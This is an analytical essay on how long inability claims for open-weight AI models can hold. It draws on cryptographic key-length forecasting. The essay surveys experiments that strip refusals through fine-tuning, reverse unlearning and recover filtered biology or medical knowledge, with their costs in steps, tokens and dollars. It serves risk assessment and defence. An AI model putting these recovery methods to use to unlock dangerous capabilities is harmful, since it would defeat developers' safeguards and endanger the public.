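Cryptographers have tried to work out the rest from the NSA's guidance. Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA tells operators to look for all elliptic curves except two larger ones, and for several systems that mostly use curves of about 256 bits. It accepts 3072-bit RSA and the 384-bit curve P-384 as temporary substitutes. Soghoian adds that Bruce Schneier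 heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. However, cryptographers call a system broken once an attack beats its claimed security, even if nobody could afford to carry it out.

This is suggestive, but the guidance describes its list as algorithms missing from the NSA's approved lists, so P-256 may appear only because the NSA had not approved it for these networks. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed, and he gave the broader advice to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, thinks P-256 has probably lost a significant part of its 128 bits of security but has no idea how much.

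Whether Lenstra and Verheul's table allowed for the loss depends on its size. Their pessimistic column for elliptic curves assumes that attack methods become twice as effective every 18 months from 1999, which amounts to a loss of 18 bits of security by 2026. If P-256 has fallen from 128 bits to 110 or more, that column allowed for the loss, even if it came all at once. A larger loss would exceed what either column allowed.

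### Does cryptanalysis keep its past pace?

Lenstra's assumption of steady progress depended on the research community staying much the same. He applied it separately to each type of system because their histories differed, and he acknowledged that "disasters can always happen".

The discrete-logarithm results are a problem for this premise even without AI, because the community did not change much in 2013. Some of the same people worked on both problems. Gaudry and Thomé helped find the quasi-polynomial algorithm and factor the 829-bit RSA number, and Kleinjung led the 768-bit factorisation. They made slow progress on RSA while the security of small-characteristic fields collapsed. A stable community may produce a steady amount of work, but how much it can discover depends on the mathematics.

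The community has also changed. AI models found the weaknesses announced in December, and the British NCSC's post *Cryptographic agility* says that cryptography is developing "more quickly than we are used to". If AI does a large share of the research, cheaper computing will lead to more of it, and the rates of hardware and cryptanalytic progress, which Lenstra treated separately, could start to rise together.

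There is still little public evidence of a lasting acceleration. The factoring records of 2026 came from better engineering of an old algorithm, and the December findings may be the easiest for a new kind of researcher to make. Valsorda finds the November paper somewhat reassuring because it shows that AI companies have been attacking the post-quantum standards and found no practical attacks. That is fair, but the evidence is limited to what the companies found with the models they had by then and chose to publish.

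Published progress in cryptanalysis may also slow while actual progress speeds up. In late November The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to int08h. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused such work, and the NSA may require security clearances and the right to see findings first, according to a Reuters report summarised by Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If the restrictions last, a forecaster who counts publications will see cryptanalysis slow down, whatever researchers elsewhere are doing.

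### Protection against faster progress and against breaks

If attack methods keep improving in the same way but faster, the projection formula still works with a corrected rate, and larger keys are enough. Lenstra and Verheul's pessimistic column gives 244 bits for elliptic-curve protection until 2040, assuming that attacks become twice as effective every 18 months. If they did so every six months from 2026, the requirement would rise by about 37 bits to 281, which a 384-bit curve would easily cover.

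A method like Shor's algorithm changes how the attacker's work grows with key length, so each extra bit adds much less work than before. Users then need a different algorithm, based on a problem that the new method does not solve. Symmetric ciphers are an exception. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, needs about the square root of the number of steps in an ordinary search, so doubling the key length restores the original level of security.

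When a break first appears, it is hard to tell whether it is a single loss of security or whether the method will keep improving. The attack on pairing-friendly curves caused one large loss, which longer keys repaired. The first small-characteristic records of February 2013 might have looked similar, but by June lengthening keys had stopped being a sensible remedy. This is why Valsorda treats P-384 and RSA only as stopgaps. They help if the December findings are a single loss, but they may not help for long if the method keeps improving.

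Testing an open-weight model against a larger attacker budget before release is the closest equivalent to choosing a longer key. It leaves a margin in case elicitation gets cheaper faster than expected. It offers much less protection against a new technique that elicits capabilities no earlier budget could reach, and the developer cannot replace copies already downloaded.

Users who don't know which algorithm will fail can combine two, so that an attacker has to break both. The most widely available combination for web traffic joins a 256-bit elliptic curve called X25519 with ML-KEM, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. Valsorda notes that the NSA now accepts this combination, against all its previous recommendations. If 256-bit curves turn out to be weak, the combination will depend mostly on ML-KEM, but it should still be no weaker than ML-KEM alone. However, ECRYPT II warned in 2009 that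 encrypting each message four times with different algorithms and huge keys would be slow and hard to manage, and that the parts could interact in ways that reduce security.

The benefit of using two schemes together depends on whether they fail independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing within the protection lifetime, the chance that both fail is 1 percent if the failures are unrelated, and up to 10 percent if they have a common cause. Elliptic curves and ML-KEM rely on different mathematics. That used to be a good reason to treat their failures as nearly unrelated, but it is a weaker one now that the same AI models can work on both problems.

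## What does it cost today to extract a dangerous capability from released weights?

Projections for ciphers start from a measure of how hard an attack is now, such as 56 bits for DES or 10,000 Mips years for a 512-bit RSA key. A projection for an open-weight model would have to start from the cost of extracting a dangerous capability from the weights today. Researchers have measured parts of this cost, which depends mainly on how the developer tried to withhold the capability. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, suppressed dangerous knowledge after the model learned it, or removed the relevant documents from the training data so that the model never learned it.

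Most of these experiments measure an attack in tokens or steps. A token is a word or part of a word, and a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning comes later and usually uses far fewer.

### Refusals

Attackers can remove refusals cheaply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. OpenAI did the same to its own model, gpt-oss, before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the model's refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0 percent, while it kept its performance on general benchmarks.

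*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences designed to make refusals harder to remove. Some are meant to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, and others to ruin the model's general abilities if anyone attempts it. The designers all assumed a limited attacker, such as one who trains for only a few steps.

Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their attacker trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through them three times in 3,375 steps. They fixed this stopping point in advance and measured the model's harmfulness along the way, on a scale from 0 to 1. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at the start, by 0.37 on average. In the most aggressive runs on Meta's Llama 3.1, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

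One defence did hold on one model, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But that model had lost much of its usefulness before the attack began, scoring 0.425 on general tests against 0.664 for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the defence would have withstood a longer attack.

They conclude that resistance at one training budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one. Someone who has searched 1 percent of DES keys knows exactly how much work the other 99 percent will take, but a defence's success over 1,000 training steps provides no comparable information about the next 1,000.

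### Suppressed knowledge

Unlearning methods try to suppress knowledge that a model acquired during pretraining, usually by disrupting how it processes dangerous text internally. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effects of these methods.

The designers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because each step can cover several examples.

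An experiment with harmless text suggests that suppressed knowledge returns quickly because it is still in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They protected some by filtering the pretraining data and others with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to biology rapidly undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models regained no knowledge of biological threats. The new text contained nothing about such threats, so the circuit-broken models could not have relearned the knowledge from it.

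### Knowledge the model never learned

Filtering the pretraining data has given the best results so far. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining collection by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats.

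*Deep Ignorance* measured the success of attacks with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right, so the paper excluded those that other models could answer from the choices alone. By this measure, models pretrained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after pretraining.

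The attack was nevertheless cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of one run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to train for 100 steps could continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They stopped after two passes through their data, whether or not the knowledge had returned, so their result is a lower limit on the price of this kind of attack. The true price could be slightly or much higher.

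Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing information. In a test with 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well once the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool would add little in such cases, because people could use the tool themselves. That seems right for a single fact, but a model might still help someone who has found fifty papers and cannot work out how they fit together. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They know of no direct test of whether large models without the background knowledge have the same disadvantage.

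In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

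These factors measure how little medicine the model has learned. They don't measure the cost of teaching it, because an attacker can train it directly on medical text, which is much faster than repeating the pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, came closer to measuring that cost. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data. For some models they also used what they call suppression, which means training the model at regular intervals during pretraining to predict a selection of the removed documents badly. They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

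| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, the attacker could undo document filtering with 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Suppression raised this to 2.09 million tokens, only 0.010 percent of the number used in pretraining.

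Here 100,000 tokens could undo filtering, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 305 million. The models, subjects and filters differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the two studies measured success differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning many of the facts needed to answer questions.

Glarou and Jaggi's results also support this. They kept attacking their two largest models well after the models predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Even then, the models with suppression did worse on medical questions than those with document filtering alone. The cost of recovery therefore depends heavily on what the attacker needs the model to do.

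### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed a much richer attacker when it tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it was about to release. Wallace and colleagues tried to simulate an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of, say, seven figures in dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. A million dollars is 20,000 times the estimated price of one run against the *Deep Ignorance* models, or about 14 doublings.

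They also had a different goal, which was to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity rather than to measure the cost of recovering a known capability. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

For biology, they trained the model on specialist tasks with access to a web browser. On OpenAI's four main tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and below o3 on the other three. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the fine-tuned model 1.2 points below o3 on what seems to be the same laboratory test, perhaps for a different version of the model. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation,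 the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model.

Much of the improvement came from removing refusals. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original model scored about zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model passed the approximate expert score of 20 percent. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues trained it specifically for this.

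The cybersecurity training, which used 264 hacking exercises, achieved less. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts may be practical when searching public code for flaws, but would be risky for someone trying to stay hidden in a live system. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which the hacking exercises did little to correct.

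The study shows roughly how far one well-funded team could get with one model in 2025. It doesn't give the price of reaching the High level, because the model didn't get there. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the model because their training data were fairly small, they used simple tools, and they did not try training it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

That filtering seems to have had little effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction. Casper and colleagues cite the result as evidence that how well filtering works depends on how developers do it. Halving the text on a subject leaves a model plenty to learn from, so the result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers tried to remove all the text on their subject.

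Comparable tests of later releases are hard to find. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release, though their survey seems to describe late 2025. Open-weight models have improved since then. Zhang mentions Kimi K2.5, which led in searching and browsing tasks when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in January 2026. The gpt-oss results are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a stronger model, and the 2026 experiments on refusals and filtering used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

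### The missing key length

Each bit added to a cipher's key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost no work for the user. Developers know of no setting for a model's weights that does the same.

The closest thing to key length in these experiments is the strength of suppression, which Glarou and Jaggi varied. Increasing it at first made medical knowledge harder to recover, with little harm to the model's general performance. Beyond a certain point, increases mainly damaged general performance and hardly slowed the attacker. In the largest model, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning required by about 20, equivalent to a little over four bits of key. It also made the model worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

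A larger model is not reliably harder to attack either. When model size grew ninefold in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, while the amount needed to undo suppression rose about fivefold. The protein study, which used models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, found that larger models cost more to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models need less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute. Even if a larger model were more expensive to attack, the attacker would usually get a more capable model for the money.

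Key lengths also depend on mathematical problems such as factoring. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but researchers have worked on it for decades and have a formula for estimating the work needed to factor a 2048-bit number from results for much smaller ones. Nobody has such a formula for fine-tuning, and Glarou and Jaggi caution that their trends may not continue in larger models or apply to genuinely dangerous capabilities. Each released model is also a new target, so years of failed attacks on one provide only limited reassurance about the next.

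Casper and colleagues note that researchers variously measure attacks in tokens, steps, computing or effort, which makes results difficult to compare. Small details can also change the results. Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier work on two defences in which changes to the random seed, the training data or the software overturned the original conclusions. In contrast, changing the random order in which an attacker tries DES keys does not change the number of keys to search, which is 2⁵⁶.

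### Is an absent capability as expensive to add as to train?

A developer could reply that a model without the dangerous capability needs no equivalent of a key length. An attacker would have to create the capability, and if that cost nearly as much as training a new model, the released weights would be little help.

The reply also implies that further protection makes little practical difference once attacking the released weights costs more than the attacker's best alternative. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a paper on models with some protected weights, points out that an attacker with much greater resources could train or adapt a different model instead.

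The published experiments support only a weak version of this reply. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, but that is about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion used in pretraining. If adding the capability took as much text as training the model, an attacker would need about 1,800 times as many tokens as the experiment tested. Glarou and Jaggi's results are more direct evidence against the reply, since even with suppression the attacker reached the chosen target with an even smaller share of the pretraining tokens.

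A plausible reason for the low cost is that a filtered model still has its command of language and general scientific knowledge, so the attacker only has to add the missing knowledge. The more this knowledge builds on what the model already has, the less it should cost to add.

The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting such viruses, including ones it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity. Fine-tuning can therefore restore part of an excluded ability, but the experiment does not show that it can restore all of it.

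The reply is stronger if the attacker's costs include data as well as computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used for fine-tuning and the related test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, about 4,000 times the estimated computing cost of one run. They suggest that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. The material they used was a fairly harmless substitute, and they suggest that truly dangerous data might be even harder to get.

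If so, an inability claim for a filtered model depends largely on the data remaining scarce. The developer cannot guarantee that, because someone else may publish or leak a suitable dataset after the release. O'Brien and colleagues also leave open how much effort it takes to build a dataset good enough for fine-tuning to work, so nobody can yet reliably estimate the cost of this part of the attack.

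## How fast does an attack on fixed weights become cheaper?

Cheaper computing, better software, better elicitation techniques and cheaper skilled labour can each make an attack on released weights cheaper, even though the weights stay the same. Only computing has a doubling time measured well enough to defend. Elicitation probably matters more, but the evidence consists of cases in which old weights suddenly performed much better, and nobody has derived a reliable rate from them.

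### Computing per dollar

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combined sales and price estimates for 24 kinds of AI chip sold between 2023 and 2025. After inflation, the performance a dollar bought grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years). At that rate, a dollar would buy about eight times as much computing after five years, or between 4.5 and 12 times as much at the ends of the range.

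Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A longer comparison gives nearly the same average. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar that the P100 did in 2016, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. An earlier Epoch study found longer doubling times of 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.46 years for all GPUs. Lenstra's 18-month doubling time is a little shorter than any of these central estimates.

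Epoch's recent figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, and the gain on a real job can differ substantially. They also use purchase prices, whereas an attacker without a data centre would probably rent, and rents have recently gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius announced it would raise the price of an H100 without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour in October 2026.

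The rise in contract prices alone offsets nine or ten months of Epoch's trend. The purchase trend is probably still the better guide for a forecast of several years, because shortages can end and someone who has already downloaded the weights can wait for prices to fall.

The effect of cheaper computing also depends on the starting price. An eightfold fall would cut the price of a $50 attack to about $6, making it affordable to hardly anyone new, but it would cut the price of a $1 million attack to about $130,000, which many more organisations could afford.

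### Software for the same model

Better software can quickly make a model cheaper to fine-tune or run, even with the same weights and the same chips. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, had 65 billion parameters, and fine-tuning it in the usual way took more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, or about ten large data-centre GPUs. Three months later, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023) reported fine-tuning it on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. The method compresses the original weights, keeps them fixed and trains only a small set of extra weights.

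This mainly lowered the entry price, since an attacker no longer needed access to a cluster. The whole job didn't become 16 times cheaper, because one GPU takes longer than ten.

Running a model has become cheaper too. The developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models, reported in September 2024 that their new version generated 1.8 times as much text per second as the July version, using the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same type of chip. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it generated 2.7 times as much.

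Nobody should expect that pace, a doubling every two months or so, to continue. The developers found and removed particular bottlenecks, and each can be removed only once. If a fine-tuning job already uses 40 percent of a chip's peak speed, better scheduling can make it at most 2.5 times faster. Any further speedup requires fewer or less precise calculations. Text generation often uses a much smaller share of peak speed, so it has more room to improve.

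A defensible doubling time would require measurements of one model on one type of chip over several years. Without them, it seems safer to treat software improvements as a series of separate savings, each cutting the cost by a factor of perhaps two to three, than as steady growth.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The effect of better elicitation on attack cost is harder to estimate, because a better technique often makes a model more capable instead of making an existing capability cheaper to use. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common scale for such improvements, called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it needs training compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

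Chain-of-thought prompting is a simple example. The user shows the model a few worked solutions, and the model then writes out its reasoning before answering. On a set of school mathematics problems, this improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the compute-equivalent gain was 540/62, or about 9. The technique needed no further training, but generating each answer took up to ten times as much compute.

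Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for more than a dozen techniques, including these.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | about 9 on some mathematics tests | none | up to 10 times |
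| Training to use a web browser | about 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent that tries several approaches | over 10 on a programming test | none | 80 times |

An attacker's effective budget depends on the cheapest way to get the same result without a new technique, which the compute-equivalent gain does not measure. A gain of 9 therefore does not mean that the attacker's money goes nine times as far. Davidson and colleagues give $50 million as the cost of GPT-4's computing. For a model that cost that much to pretrain, a technique with a gain of 5 that costs 0.01 percent of pretraining would give an attacker, for $5,000, an improvement that would otherwise require another $200 million of pretraining. But few attackers would have considered pretraining. On release day they might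 have achieved the same result by generating thousands of answers and checking them, at a cost between $5,000 and $200 million.

The estimates don't give a growth rate either. Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other researchers' published results, which are mostly successes, and found that the gains varied greatly by task. A model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools had a gain of more than 20 on some tests and none in translation. They found smaller gains from chain of thought in newer models.

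Developers now build many of these techniques into a model before they release it. An attacker gains little by prompting a model to reason step by step if it already does so. Developers also use some of these techniques in their own tests, as OpenAI did when it gave gpt-oss a browser for the biology tasks. A projection should therefore count only the improvements that come after the release-day test, and the techniques of 2020 to 2023 are weak evidence of how large those will be.

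### One set of weights over ten months

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B gives more direct evidence, because several groups have retrained it since its release in September 2024. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions, each with reasoning and an answer generated by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost $16 to $31 at the 2026 rents above.

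Before this training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. Afterwards it solved 15. Making it reason for longer, by adding the word "Wait" where it would have stopped, raised the number to 17.

Also in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its own reasoning model, R1. Nvidia used several million examples from a later version of R1 to train OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which it released that July. The last column of the table gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which guessing gets about 25 percent.

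| Date | Training added to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | none, as released | 27% | 49% |
| January 2025 | 1,000 examples, with longer reasoning | 57% | 60% |
| January 2025 | about 800,000 examples | 73% | 62% |
| July 2025 | several million examples | 89% | 73% |

The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek started from Alibaba's plain pretrained version, while the other two started from the version tuned to follow instructions. The groups also scored their models differently, and some of the later training data may have resembled the test questions. Still, the weights seem to have gained a great deal from examples that other models supplied after the weights were released.

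Someone who tested the released model in September 2024 with that month's public methods would have had trouble predicting its later scores. Public collections of long reasoning examples barely existed then, and scores jumped within months once strong reasoning models could produce them. In that respect, elicitation looks more like the sudden breaks in cryptography than the slow progress on RSA.

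These scores don't give a doubling time. To calculate one, researchers would have to fix a target score and find the lowest cost of reaching it at successive dates. The cost of Nvidia's result on release day is unknown because the result relied on examples from a DeepSeek model that did not yet exist.

### Help from newer models

In all three Qwen experiments, other models supplied the training data. Such models can also do part of the engineering, such as cleaning data, writing training scripts, starting runs and diagnosing failures. This matters because skilled labour may cost an attacker much more than chips.

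OpenAI estimated that, for tasks in its own research that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23 percent without human help in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

A rough calculation shows how fast labour might be getting cheaper. Suppose a project consists entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, people do everything the agents cannot finish, and delegating and checking take no time. People would then have done 77 percent of the work in March and 54 percent in October. At that pace, the human share halves every 14 months. The same calculation for the longer tasks gives 17 months. Two dates are not enough to establish a trend, and the figures are optimistic for whoever is saving the labour because they leave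 out the time spent delegating and checking.

The agents also cost money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some used up to $23,000. Five days at the median rate would cost $12,000, hundreds of times as much as the computing for the s1 training run. An attacker would probably need less than an OpenAI researcher does, but agents still replace part of the labour cost with a computing cost.

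OpenAI's figures are weak evidence about attackers because they come from a company with its own tools, expert staff and some models that outsiders cannot use. Its researchers choose which tasks to hand over and can recognise a bad result. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. A novice might not know when to intervene. The tasks also concern AI research, so they don't show whether an agent could replace a biologist in judging whether a model's laboratory advice is correct.

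Less reassuringly, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which is a large part of fine-tuning. They did worst at writing code for serving models, succeeding at 25 percent of those tasks, but an attacker can download free software for that. Most steps in malicious fine-tuning also look like ordinary machine learning, so a closed model's safeguards might not recognise them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested public models, which an attacker is more likely to have. Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concludes that these abilities are rising quickly, which suggests that the trend is not confined to OpenAI.

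### Rates for new models

Published rates of AI progress are often much faster than any of the rates above. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, which means it halves every four to five months. If attacks on fixed weights became cheaper at that rate, an attack would be between 3,000 and 100,000 times cheaper after five years, compared with eight times for computing alone.

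This rate compares successive models. A small model trained with better data and methods may later reach a score that once required a large, expensive one. Someone who keeps using the old weights gets none of that saving, because those weights still have the same number of parameters and need roughly the same calculations for each word. Progress in pretraining also leaves released weights unchanged, even if a developer can train an equally good model next year with a third of the compute.

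The two kinds of progress are connected, however. Better pretraining produces better models, which can supply training examples for old weights, as DeepSeek's did for Qwen. The old weights therefore benefit from progress in pretraining, but measuring how much requires experiments on those weights. An attacker could also switch to the newer model. That affects how long an inability claim has to hold, but it doesn't make the original release cheaper to attack.

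### Gains that overlap

Multiplying the separate gains would also exaggerate the rate, because some of them describe the same improvement. The jump in Qwen's scores, for example, could count as better training data, longer reasoning or help from newer models, so multiplying a growth rate for each would count one experiment three times.

Gains from computing and software also overlap. New chips often reach their rated speed only after programmers have written software for them, so assuming the full rated speed from the first day and then adding the software improvement counts part of the gain twice. Cheaper computing also lowers the price of running agents, so a fall in the cost of agent labour may already include that saving.

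Even separate techniques do not combine predictably. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, researchers fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. The compute-equivalent gain was about 5 on science and engineering tests and over 67 on mathematics tests. The researchers then had the model answer each question many times and submitted its most common answer. With both techniques, the gain was over 6 on the science and engineering tests and over 2,000 on the mathematics tests. Most of these figures are lower limits, so the comparison is rough, but the second technique seems to have added a lot in mathematics and perhaps very little in science and engineering. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement such techniques can provide in total.

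A more reliable method is to rerun the complete attack on the original weights with current tools and compare its cost with what the release-day attack cost to achieve the same result. The ratio of the two costs includes every gain once, whatever caused it.

### Do the gains level off?

A cipher's key has a fixed length, and an attacker who can search every key has nothing left to gain. A model's weights are fixed too, so gains from better elicitation might slow as attackers extract more of what the weights contain. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. If fine-tuning mainly brings out that knowledge, the gains should stop once the attacker has brought out all of it.

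The s1 experiments partly fit this idea. The 1,000 training questions, drawn from a pool of 59,000, seem too few to teach the model much new mathematics. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours instead of seven, but the model solved only one more AIME problem, 16 instead of 15.

But the limit rose when better examples became available. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 71 percent on GPQA Diamond, and the Qwen model trained on its examples scored 62. The later version of R1 scored 81 percent, and Nvidia's model, trained on that version's examples, scored 73. Both times, the retrained model scored eight or nine points below the model that supplied its examples. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and Nvidia also used more data, but they suggest that the apparent limit of the weights may partly be a limit of the training data.

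Attackers can also keep some of the knowledge outside the weights. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model could look up similar passages in a large database while it predicted text. On one collection of Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million parameters did better than an ordinary one with 7.5 billion, a compute-equivalent gain of 43. On two other tests the database made almost no difference. A database helps when it contains the answer, but it does not by itself make a model better at planning or at noticing its own mistakes.

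A ceiling seems most plausible for such general abilities. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques work only on large enough models, so a small model may gain little from methods developed for its successors. The general weaknesses behind most of gpt-oss's hacking failures may be a limit of the model or only of the training OpenAI tried. Qwen's low AIME score in September 2024 could also have looked like a limit of the model.

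A ceiling on capability would help the developer only if it were below the level at which the model becomes dangerous. It would not protect refusals, which attackers can already remove cheaply.

A developer could look for such a ceiling by repeating the attack with more data and with examples from increasingly strong models. If scores keep rising as the models supplying the examples get stronger, the developer has no basis for assuming that the scores will level off. If they stop rising well below the dangerous level, that is some evidence of a ceiling, but it is weaker evidence for the later years of the claim because the developer can only use models that exist on release day.

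## For how many years must an inability claim hold?

The number of years matters because an attacker's gains compound. If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the same sum buys about a quarter more computing after six months and about 60 times as much after ten years. The owner of encrypted data can usually say when it will no longer need to be secret, and NIST's rule for choosing an algorithm depends on that date. A model has no such date, because how long a capability stays dangerous depends on what other tools attackers can get and how well everyone else can protect themselves.

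### Three possible end points

An inability claim could stop mattering once another freely available model offers the same capability, because an attacker would then download that model instead of spending money on the old one. It could also stop mattering once society has defences that make the capability harmless, such as fixes for the software flaws it could exploit. Or the weights might become impractical to use, for instance because working machines can no longer run them.

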